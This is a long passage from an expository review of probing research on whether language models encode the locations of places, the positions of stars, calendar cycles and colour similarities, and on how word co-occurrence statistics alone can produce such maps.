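If a model encodes where places are, it should be able to identify which of two places is farther west. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked text-only models such questions about 506 wards (small electoral districts) in British metropolitan areas. They paired each question with its opposite, for example whether one ward is east of another and whether it is west of it, and defined consistency as the share of pairs in which a model answered both questions correctly.

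Llama-3.1-8B answered 55 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, with a consistency of 26 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 49 per cent of the time but had a consistency of only 0.3 per cent, so it must have given the same answer to both questions in nearly every pair. Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose to 62 and 40 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning, and to 72 and 49 per cent when it had to choose among three named wards.

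The models' use of "close" also varied with the question format. The researchers estimated the distance at which each model switched from calling two wards close to calling them far apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was about 17 km in yes-or-no questions and 43 km in multiple-choice questions. People also use "close" differently in different contexts, so this may not be a mistake about distance, but it makes the answers a poor guide to any underlying map. Adding measurements to the questions did not help the models, even when the researchers stated the distance that counted as close.

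Radouane and colleagues also fitted probes, and for most models these were more than 99.9 per cent accurate on a random selection of questions. But the probes had to identify what kind of relation a question was about, such as direction or distance, which is clear from words like "west" and "far". Their high accuracy is therefore not evidence that the activations encode where the wards are. Probes on the Mistral models scored much lower, between 53 and 58 per cent, although these models answered multiple-choice questions about as well as the Qwen models did.

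A model might know well-documented places but be unable to fill in the gaps between them. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, using descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. They gave each model a location to describe and scored its description by how similar it was to the one in the listing. GPT-OSS, the only text-only model of the three, scored 0.405 for Los Angeles before any further training, while picking another listing's description at random scored 0.441. However, the random descriptions already sound like Airbnb listings, so the model's low score partly reflects style.

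Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on some districts and tested them on others. They gave the location either as written coordinates or as a continuous code, a list of numbers that varies smoothly with position. These are the scores of GPT-OSS for Los Angeles:

| Form of the location | Districts used in training | Unseen districts |
|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 0.558 | 0.533 |
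| Continuous code | 0.556 | 0.552 |

Copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations scored 0.521 in the unseen districts. The fine-tuned model did better whether it received locations as written coordinates or as a continuous code, so it had learned something about how neighbourhoods vary across the city. Its advantage was small with written coordinates, probably because two nearby points can have quite different digits. The continuous code removes that difficulty by supplying the structure of space, but a model that receives it is no longer text-only, so the better result doesn't show what a language model learns from text.

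These findings are compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's, because a model can encode roughly where well-known cities are and still perform badly on obscure districts, as Llama-2's New York scores suggested. Together, the two studies show that a decodable map is a poor predictor of how well a model reasons about space. But they used different models and places, so they cannot show whether Llama-2's errors about relations between cities match errors in its encoded coordinates.

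### The night sky as seen from Earth

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) studied seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, including Llama-3.3 and Mistral Large 2. They used the names of 188 celestial objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 others such as galaxies and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences that were about closeness but didn't mention coordinates, such as "in star atlases X lies close to".

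Astronomers give a star's position in the sky by its declination δ and right ascension α, which work like latitude and longitude. The researchers converted these into a point on a sphere of radius 1:

x = sin δ, y = cos δ · sin α, z = cos δ · cos α

They then kept only the eight directions in which the activations varied most and fitted a linear probe for x, y and z. To predict each object's position, they fitted the probe to the other 187. Across the models other than gpt-oss-120b, the highest R² at any layer ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, and the lowest median error ranged from 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would be off by about 90 degrees.

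Leaving out one object at a time is an easier test than leaving out a whole country. When the probe has to place the star Betelgeuse, it has already learned where to put the star's constellation, Orion, so a model that only associated the two names could get Betelgeuse roughly right. Constellations typically have a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so errors of 12 to 21 degrees are about what such an association would produce. Leaving out an entire region of the sky would be a better test.

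Berdnikov and Liokumovich had to rule out a flat chart with right ascension (α) and declination (δ) as its axes, since such a chart resembles the sphere in many respects. The chart and the sphere differ most clearly at the chart's edges. Stars on the celestial equator at α = 1° and α = 359° are neighbours in the sky but lie at opposite ends of the chart. They compared the distances between objects in the activations with the distances each layout predicts. Right ascension as a flat coordinate contributed nothing, so the layout in the activations wraps around as the sky does.

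The sphere does not include the stars' distances from Earth. Sirius is about 9 light years away, and Wezen, in the same constellation, is well over 1,000. They look close together in the sky, so a layout that records only directions puts them close together. The researchers checked whether more distant stars lay farther from the centre of the layout, and found only weak correlations that differed between models. Constellations did tend to lie farther out than stars, but this does not reflect distance, because a constellation is a region of the sky with no single distance from Earth.

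The layout therefore reflects directions as seen from Earth. These are real facts about the stars, so the absence of distance does not show that the models represent only text. However, people have described this arrangement for thousands of years, and texts that mention one star often mention its neighbours in the sky. The prompts were only about apparent closeness, which does not depend on distance from Earth. Prompts about how long a star's light takes to reach Earth might reveal a different layout.

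The results depended strongly on the prompt. With more general beginnings, such as "the temperature of X is", the R² fell almost to zero in the top eight directions and was low even in the top 32. By contrast, the prompt hardly affected Llama-2's map of cities. Some information about the stars' positions may remain in less prominent directions. Either the models assemble the sky layout only when a question requires it, or the words about closeness bring out associations between neighbouring names.

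It is also unclear what, if anything, the models use the layout for. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that could reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1 degree of their true positions. Even gpt-oss-120b, which had the weakest layout, did so for over 70 per cent. The models therefore have much more accurate information than the layout contains, possibly memorised from star catalogues. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not edit the layout, so the use test has not been run.

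### Several names for one place, and one name for several places

Gurnee and Tegmark's prompts are only a weak version of the invariance test because they change the words around a name but not the name itself. The two researchers report a separate score for each prompt but don't report whether a probe fitted with one prompt works with another, so part of the stability across prompts could come from refitting the probe.

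Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) come closest to a proper test in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They collected sentences that mention the same person, place or organisation under different names, and measured whether the activations for these mentions formed a group. A score of 1 means that every group is complete and separate from the others. Across five models, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.8. In Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, so the model groups different names for the same entity as it processes the sentence.

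The result was much weaker for names that share few letters. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.5 on names as dissimilar as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", which the same Spanish basketball team has played under. This matters because Maputo and Lourenço Marques also share few letters. The activations might also form a group because sentences about the same team tend to discuss similar things in similar words.

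Translation changes the words more thoroughly. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) compared facts about cities across languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch. The activations might be the sum of one part for Ottawa and another for the language. When the researchers blended the activations from the two languages, the model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracy in each language alone. This suggests that the languages share an encoding of the answer, which may or may not include Ottawa's location.

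The discrimination test needs places that share a name, and they are common. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) found that 17 per cent of the 51,249 place names in one database belonged to more than one place. Studies of decoded coordinates have mostly avoided shared names. Gurnee and Tegmark, who noted that the United States has 31 Washington Counties, removed American cities and counties with duplicate names unless one place had at least twice the population of the next. Chen and colleagues added the district to each name, as in "London, Ontario", which prevents confusion but also gives the model a large hint about the location.

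Sakata and colleagues did include names shared by different things. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 at separating these, better than they did at grouping different names for the same thing. In Llama-2-7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were mixed together before the first layer and clearly separated by layer 8. The researchers gave the model each sentence twice and used the second mention, after the model had processed the whole context. But passages about Tbilisi and Atlanta differ in many ways, so the separation need not involve location.

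Researchers have therefore tested whether models treat different names as referring to the same thing. But none of these studies applied a coordinate probe, without refitting it, to a city's former name or to two cities that share a name, such as Tripoli in Libya and Tripoli in Lebanon.

### Stored knowledge and current tracking

In late 2019 Betelgeuse began to grow unusually dim. People who looked at Orion could see the difference, because the change in the star's light changed their visual states. A language model trained before then would have kept producing the same activations for "Betelgeuse", because its state depends on what people wrote about the star before training ended.

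Storing knowledge about a thing is different from tracking something that is now affecting the system. The decoded information about cities, death years and stars is stored knowledge, which the name in the prompt retrieves. The theories that appeal to constancy mostly concern tracking, as when a toad sees a worm and the toad's state changes if the worm leaves. For stored knowledge, a state that stays the same across many inputs means that many cues retrieve the same record, which is useful but isn't tracking.

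Language models also track changing states, though usually within the text. Othello-GPT's internal board changes with each move, and the taxi model's encoded position changes with each turn. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) used probes to recover both the fixed coordinates of places and the changing position at each step of a route. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested models on several spatial tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic. Performance differed least between the languages when the task was to update a position using coordinates. In such tasks, the encoded position depends on the prompt, so it moves north when the prompt describes a taxi turning north, whether or not the taxi exists.

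If a harbour authority fed a ship's position reports into a text-only model every minute, the model's state for the ship would change because the ship had moved, even though the influence reached the model only as tokens. This would resemble perception much more closely than a decoded latitude for Maputo does, and it would raise the distality problem in its original form.

Cities stay where they are, so their locations can't show whether a model tracks the world or only stores what its training texts said. A location that was correct in those texts is still correct years later. Populations are more informative because they change. Heinzerling and Inui could edit a model's activations to change its answer about the population of the German town of Zittau, just as they could with birth years. But if people move away from Zittau, the stored figure will be out of date, and nothing in the activations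 will correct it.

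## How word co-occurrence alone produces maps and calendars

A bridge joins Copenhagen and Malmö, so people who write about it tend to name both cities. Other cities are mentioned together because they belong to the same municipality or suffered the same natural disaster. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard conjectured in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) that thousands of such co-occurrences could give a language model a fairly detailed map, even if its training text contained no coordinates.

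If word co-occurrence alone could produce a map, decoding one from Llama-2 would not show that the model represents anything beyond patterns in text. Researchers have tested whether it can by looking for maps in the word counts themselves, starting well before large language models existed.

### Maps made from word counts

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, measured the similarity of the contexts in which the names of 50 large US cities appeared in samples of three American newspapers from the mid-1990s. They then used a standard statistical technique to arrange the cities on a plane, with cities that had similar contexts close together. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. They hypothesized that "cities that are located together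 are debated together".

An arrangement of this kind has no north. It could be upside down or a mirror image and fit the newspapers equally well. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, solved this problem with the words for the compass points. They took static vectors for 25 European capitals in eight languages and defined a city's linguistic latitude as

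cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

where cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. Real latitude accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in linguistic latitude, and real longitude for 10 per cent of the variation in linguistic longitude. These are weak maps, but the formula has no weights fitted to an atlas, so the geography in them can't have come from a probe.

Probes recover much more. Barenholtz fitted linear probes to two widely used sets of static word vectors, GloVe and Word2Vec, in the first version of his study (March 2026), using 100 cities from six continents and 194 historical figures from Homer to Stephen Hawking. The table gives R² on held-out names.

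| Property | GloVe | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Longitude | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average temperature | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Birth year | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Elevation | −0.02 | 0.14 |

The predicted birth years were off by about 350 years on average, so the vectors can be used to distinguish ancient people from modern ones but not to tell when a particular person was born. The city scores come from only about 20 held-out cities. On the tens of thousands of places that Gurnee and Tegmark compiled, the same kind of vector scored lower.

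Barenholtz also searched about 17,000 common English words for those whose similarity to a city's name best tracked the city's temperature. "Dengue", "cyclone" and "coconut" were associated with warm cities. "Chemist", "physicist" and "violinist" were associated with cold ones, more strongly than "skiing" was. English texts often mention chemists in connection with northern European cities, which happen to be cold, so a probe can use the word to predict temperature even though chemists have no effect on it. A cold city that English texts rarely connect with chemists or violinists, perhaps Ulaanbaatar, would therefore suit the dissociation test, because a probe relying on these words would overestimate its temperature.

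To see how much the map depends on particular kinds of word, Barenholtz removed from the GloVe vectors every direction that country names span. The R² for latitude fell by 0.41. Removing six categories of word at once, including climate terms and region names, lowered it from 0.71 to 0.27, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.05. Barenholtz repeated this on about 33,500 places in the revised version of the study and found a much smaller effect. Removing country names lowered the R² for latitude by about 0.10, from 0.47, compared with 0.03 for random words of similar frequency. The map in the larger sample must be spread over many more words than it appeared to be in the first version.

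The small sample also seems to have hidden some properties, such as population. With 3,527 cities, Liétard and colleagues found that a linear probe on Word2Vec predicted population with 63 per cent less squared error than the same probe fitted to shuffled labels. The first version of Barenholtz's paper, with its smaller sample, had found no trace of population in the vectors, and Barenholtz took this as a sign that word counts record only some facts about cities.

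### How much the language models add

In 2021, Liétard and colleagues fitted probes to GPT-2 and to the large and small versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two models that predict missing words. The average error in a city's position was between 2,500 and 5,000 km, and Word2Vec did about as well as the best of these language models. Still, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

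Much of the geographic information that probes find in one small model is already in its token vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports probes on Pythia-160m, which has 160 million parameters, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. The vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer, which are also static, gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing these vectors through layers with random parameters reduced R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored reliably but only slightly higher than the random ones.

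Larger models add more. The revised version of Barenholtz's study reports these scores for places and historical figures that have their own entry in a set of static word vectors learned from Wikipedia. FastText is another such set.

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
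| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Part of the gap comes from how static vectors represent names. The vector for "San Jose" is the average of the vectors for "san" and "jose", and "Georgia" has one vector for both the country and the American state. The Wikipedia vectors avoid this by giving each place its own vector. They reached an R² of about 0.8 for coordinates, which matches Pythia-2.8B and closes roughly two-thirds of the gap between fastText and Llama-2-7B. So most of the language models' advantage in this comparison could come from their ability to identify which place a name refers to, rather than from a better map.

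Llama-2-7B seems to encode more about where places lie within a country. Barenholtz subtracted from its activations everything that a place's country could predict, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Perfect predictions would score 1, and a model that only sorted places into countries would score 0. When he also subtracted everything that the GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of Llama-2's information about where places lie within countries is therefore not a linear function of the GloVe vectors, although a richer record of word associations might contain it.

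For dates, using the same procedure to remove the century of death and the GloVe vectors from the activations left a correlation of only 0.03 within centuries. A high R² for dates can also come from rough knowledge. Someone who knew only whether each figure died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later would score 0.80, about the same as Llama-2-7B.

Barenholtz also left out whole continents when fitting the probes, a harder version of Gurnee and Tegmark's test, which left out countries. With every set of vectors, the probes' predictions were worse overall than guessing the average location for every place. For the Americas, the median error in longitude was more than 140 degrees even with Llama-2-7B. If the activations simply contained latitude and longitude, a probe fitted to the rest of the world should still have worked.

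### From a table of associations to a circle

A theory of why word counts produce maps also suggests what they contain in place of plain coordinates. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the association between two words i and j:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢ is how common word i is, and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear near each other. The association is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and negative if they do so less often. Training a model such as Word2Vec approximately amounts to finding a vector for each word such that multiplying two words' vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their association.

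Suppose the only words are the names of the seasons. Each has an association of 1.0 with itself, 0.2 with its neighbours and −0.6 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns of numbers that change only in scale when multiplied by the table. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which is 1 for winter and −1 for summer. Multiplying the winter row by it gives 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the spring row gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The full result is (1.6, 0, −1.6, 0), which is the original pattern times 1.6, so its eigenvalue is 1.6. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) also has an eigenvalue of 1.6. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 0.8, and the alternating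 pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0, so it contributes nothing to the vectors.

To get the vectors, one scales each pattern to length 1 and multiplies it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

winter = (0.45, 0.89, 0)

spring = (0.45, 0, 0.89)

summer = (0.45, −0.89, 0)

autumn = (0.45, 0, −0.89)

Winter and summer then give 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which matches the table. The first entry is the same for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it and leaves the seasons in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.89.

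The table says nothing about circles. The circle appears because each association depends only on how far apart two seasons are, and not on which two they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and they prove that the same thing happens with any number of words spaced evenly around a cycle. The patterns are then waves, and the vector for a word at position x is

√(2/n) · (√λ₁ cos k₁x, √λ₁ sin k₁x, √λ₂ cos k₂x, √λ₂ sin k₂x, …)

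where n is the number of words, each k is the frequency of a wave and each λ its eigenvalue. This is a Fourier series, the standard way of building a function out of waves. With n = 4 and λ₁ = 1.6, the radius of the first circle is √(2 × 1.6 / 4), or 0.89 again.

Historical years do not form a cycle, so their vectors lie on an open curve. The researchers found that the association between two years falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case the wave of frequency k has an amplitude of

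√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. Slow waves are therefore larger than fast ones. The slow waves give the curve its overall shape, and the fast ones add the ripples that other researchers had noticed in language models. Places on a map work in a similar way, with waves that run across the map in two dimensions.

This explains why a linear probe can read a date or a latitude, since a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe using r waves can read a timeline with a squared error at most roughly proportional to 1/r. For a map the bound is proportional to 1/√r, so halving the error may take four times as many waves instead of twice as many. A sum of waves that approximates a straight line in one region need not do so elsewhere, which may partly explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on continents they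 were not fitted to.

The theory fits real text fairly well. In 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the associations among months and among years have nearly the symmetry that the proofs assume. The word vectors had the predicted shapes, and their waves had the right frequencies and relative sizes, though usually not the right absolute size. The months also formed a circle in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model from Google, and the years formed a curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, a table based only on the distances between states predicted the broad patterns in both the word vectors and Gemma's activations.

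### Where words and calendar disagree

The static vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. Gemma's activations have the same distortion when the input is only the name of a month. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer, and the months come closer to a true circle.

In this small dissociation test, the static vector for "May" reflects the word's overall statistics, while the language model, given some context, places "May" in its calendar position. This rules out the simplest textual reading, in which the model's state for "May" records only which words appear near that string across all its uses. The state could still be a record of which words appear near "May" in sentences about months, which would also put it on the circle.

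Other distortions seem to come from the text. The curve for years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model has similar activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935. Those years have little in common apart from their digits, so the similarity reflects the proximal input, much as perceived size still depends partly on the retinal image when size constancy is incomplete.

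### A circle of months without month-to-month counts

The proofs so far concern associations among the months themselves. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on them by setting every association between two months to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They kept the rest of the table, which covered 25,000 words, and computed vectors with 1,000 entries. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the researchers left "May" out when finding the circle because of its double meaning. The vectors also very nearly reproduced the deleted associations.

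The circle remains because many other words vary with the seasons. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a modified version of the season example, all 16 associations in the original table are zero, and the table also includes the words "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", which have no associations with each other. "Ski" has an association of 1.0 with winter, 0.2 with spring and autumn, and −0.6 with summer, and the other three words follow the same pattern for their own seasons. The two strongest positive patterns in this larger table again place the seasons on a circle, now with a radius of 0.63. Winter and summer are on opposite sides because words such as "ski" and "beach" have opposite associations with them, even though the direct association between the two seasons is zero.

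In the real data, the months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the calendar. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough, because people use them equally often all year.

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones controlled which words occurred together. They found that standard models based on word counts could rebuild a map only when city names appeared together directly, while a model that stores individual instances could rebuild one without this. The standard models probably failed in the other cases because the controlled texts lacked the thousands of other words that vary with location in ordinary writing. If so, both results fit the view that a map needs some set of word counts that depend on location, and that natural text has many such sets.

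### One cause behind many counts

Karkada and colleagues explain the surviving circle with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that shapes many observed ones. In their model, the latent variable is the time of year t, and each word i has a season tᵢ in which it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is largest when t equals tᵢ and falls off on either side. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives

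P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The symmetry that the earlier proofs assumed is now a consequence of having a common cause. The model also explains why deleting counts does so little damage. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 of the 625 million entries in the table.

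A defender of the textual reading can accept all of this. The proofs derive a circle from a table of counts without referring to the Earth's orbit, and would hold for any text with the same counts, whatever had produced it. Karkada and colleagues conclude that these shapes come from the statistical symmetries of language.

But the counts also reflect the world. The words that appear near "ski", near "frost" and near "December" all imply the same circle because the time of year affects snow, holidays and harvests, and people write about those. Without a common cause, this agreement would be very unlikely. This is why Karkada and colleagues can trace the geometry to text and still say that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding".

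The argument resembles Schulte's proposal that a state represents its least disjunctive normal cause, meaning the one that can be described with the fewest "or"s. If the vector for "December" represented patterns of words, it would have to represent a list such as "near 'January', or near 'ski', or near 'frost'". The time of year is a single cause shared by every item on that list. The deletion experiment removes some of the items, and the months still form a circle, just as a kangaroo rat's internal state for "snake" still occurs when one cue is missing.

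Balthazar's objection about the brightest region also applies here. The strongest seasonal pattern in the whole table of associations is a single property of the text, and deleting the month-to-month counts does not change it. It can be described in a few words, without an "or". This pattern exists only because of the seasons, and changing the word counts would not change when it snows. But this does not solve the distality problem, which also arises for vision even though a snake causes its image on the retina and not the reverse. The latent variable shows that the counts have a common cause in the world, but leaves open whether the vectors are about that cause.

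Which latent variable the text reflects also matters. In English Wikipedia, "ski" is associated with December, but New Zealand's ski season runs through the southern winter. The static vectors therefore record the time of year as northern writers experience it. A language model can use context, so a researcher could give it sentences about skiing in New Zealand and check whether its activations move to the part of the circle near July. If they did, the model's state would be following the local season despite the more common association between skiing and December.

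### A map of Middle-earth

Fictional places are a problem for the argument from a common cause. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, counted how often the names of cities appeared together in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The counts predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. One spatial variable explains many counts, as with real cities, but these cities don't exist. If a common spatial cause were enough to show that vectors built from such counts represent places in the world, the vectors for Tolkien's cities would do so too.

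Even if Middle-earth is a disguised Europe, no real city has coordinates that could be used to check the vector for Minas Tirith, the capital of Gondor. Boklund-Lagopoulou and Lagopoulos argue that Europe is the geographical referent of Tolkien's trilogy, but they find no systematic one-to-one correspondence between Middle-earth and Europe.

A more promising candidate for the common cause is Tolkien's own conception of Middle-earth, including the maps he drew. *Dungeons for Science* (2019) describes a clearer case. In fantasy role-playing games, the person who runs the game prepares a map, and the players explore the place it shows without seeing the whole. Their stories agree because they are all based on the same map. Such a map is a real object outside the text, so the counts from Tolkien's books may still reflect something beyond the words, though not a real continent.

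If the vectors for Middle-earth represent what Tolkien had in mind, the vectors for Europe might represent what writers believe about European cities rather than the cities themselves. Writers' beliefs come later in the causal chain than the cities do, and Schulte's condition of immediacy favours later causes when the candidates are otherwise equal.

Counting words could produce vectors about different kinds of thing for Middle-earth and for real cities. If we prefer non-disjunctive causes, we take a vector to represent a single cause rather than a long list such as "what this writer believed, or what that writer believed, or …". For Middle-earth, that cause is Tolkien's conception, the only one there is to cite. For Maputo, a training set contains the work of millions of writers, and the best explanation of why so many of their beliefs agree is where Maputo is. The vector for Maputo would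 therefore represent the city's location.

Evidence from people provides some support for this view. In a second part of their study, Louwerse and Benesh asked participants to estimate the locations of cities in Middle-earth after either reading Tolkien's texts or memorising a map. The two groups gave very similar estimates. This is no reason to deny that people who learn about Mozambique from books have beliefs about Mozambique. Being able to form a map of an imaginary place seems compatible with representing real places, but it shows that a map's shape does not by itself determine what the map represents.

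The argument from many writers is weakest where the writers share a mistake. Louwerse and Zwaan mention the well-known example that people misjudge whether Reno, Nevada, is farther west than San Diego, California. Reno is farther west by more than two degrees of longitude, although Nevada as a whole lies east of California. If most writers have this wrong, their shared belief would explain the co-occurrence counts better than Reno's real location does.

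Text and people's beliefs seem to share some distortions. Gatti and colleagues asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities was farther north. Real differences in latitude better predicted which answers would be correct, but differences in latitude estimated from text better predicted how quickly students answered correctly. Neither result shows whether text shaped people's mental maps or the reverse.

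Shared mistakes are therefore useful for a dissociation test on language models. A probe fitted to other cities could show whether a model places a city where it is or where people tend to think it is. Reno would be a poor choice because its surprising position makes a good quiz question, so the training text probably states it outright. A better test would use less famous pairs of cities whose positions people get wrong but whose misplacement no one has written about.

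## Colour similarities learned from text

Sighted people find red more similar to orange than to green. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou led a study of whether models trained on text arrange colour words according to the same similarities. Colour is a good test because vision scientists have measured how similar colours look to people, and a text-only model receives no visual input.

### A measure of how different two colours look

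Researchers usually measure colour similarity with CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976. It gives each colour three coordinates: L* runs from black to white, a* from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. In its simplest form, the difference between two colours is the ordinary distance between their positions:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

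The designers of CIELAB wanted equal distances between colours to look like roughly equal differences. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gives about 2.3 as the smallest distance that people notice under controlled conditions. Colours at (60, 40, 20) and (60, 43, 24) are a distance of 5 apart, so most people could distinguish them side by side.

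CIELAB describes human vision as well as surfaces. Two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same, and CIELAB then gives them the same position. A model whose colour words matched CIELAB would therefore match how colours look to people with typical colour vision.

Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors of one-word colour names with the CIELAB positions of coloured chips. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes their two methods. The first, representational similarity analysis, measures the distances between all pairs of colours in the model and in CIELAB, then correlates the two sets of distances. The second is a linear probe that predicts CIELAB coordinates from the vectors. They found a better-than-chance correspondence with both methods, and warm colours fitted better on average than cool ones. The better fit for warm colours may reflect how people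 talk. Edward Gibson and colleagues reported in 2017 that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones, and that the objects people talk about tend to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds.

### Colour names in a rotated space

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect colour names to positions in a colour space using examples in its prompt. They used 367 names with their RGB codes, which give the strength of a screen's red, green and blue light. Red, for example, is (255, 0, 0). Each prompt listed 60 to 70 codes with their names and ended with a code for the model to name. In the harder version, the examples were six basic colours and many shades from one region, such as the reds, while the test colours came from outside that region.

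A model might remember colour charts from the web. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole set of codes by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each name then had an unfamiliar code, but the colours kept their distances from one another. In a second control, they assigned the names to codes at random, which did not preserve those distances. They also tested compass directions, using grids of zeros with a single 1 whose position showed the direction. GPT-3 was the largest of the five text-only models they tested, and the table gives the share of its first answers that were correct.

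| Test items | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours from other regions | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Colours chosen at random | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Directions not shown in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Rotation made almost no difference, so GPT-3 was not relying on memorised codes. Without any examples, it named only 7.3 per cent of the original codes correctly. The four smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, scored 0.11 or less on colours from other regions.

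The colour scores are less impressive than they look, because an answer counted as correct if it was part of the full name. A model that saw the code for navy blue could answer "blue", the name of the nearest basic colour in the prompt, and get full credit. This strategy would work equally well after a rotation and would fail when the names were random. The model would need to compare the numbers in the codes, but not to know how blue relates to other colours. When Patel and Pavlick accepted only exact names, the scores in one version of the test fell to 0.19 for the original codes, 0.18 for the rotated codes and 0.08 for the random ones.

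The directions provide better evidence because the model could not copy the answers from the prompt. After seeing examples of north, east and northeast, it had to produce "south", "west" or "southwest". Its low score in the random version shows that it was not just naming directions missing from the prompt. But when the prompt showed only the four main directions, GPT-3 scored 0.12 on combinations such as "northeast", about the same as guessing.

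GPT-3's success with rotated codes also shows that the relations between words do little by themselves to determine which code each colour name goes with. The model could attach "red" to the wrong code as easily as to the right one, provided the other names moved with it, and the examples in the prompt determined which code it used.

### Six models and many languages

Loyola and colleagues examined the activations of six models in much more detail. Five were trained only on text (Gemma 2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5), and the sixth, PaliGemma 2, was also trained on images. The main data were 8,521 colour descriptions in ten languages, mostly plain ones such as "dark green", and 21,364 descriptions in six languages that were more inventive, such as "garden's darkest night". People had written each description for a particular colour with known CIELAB coordinates.

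At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of a description. They then made a table of similarities between all pairs of descriptions, with entries

K(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between two descriptions and σ is the median distance. An entry is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 for distant ones. They made a second table from the CIELAB distances, centred both tables and scaled them to the same size. The alignment score is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and near 0 if they are unrelated.

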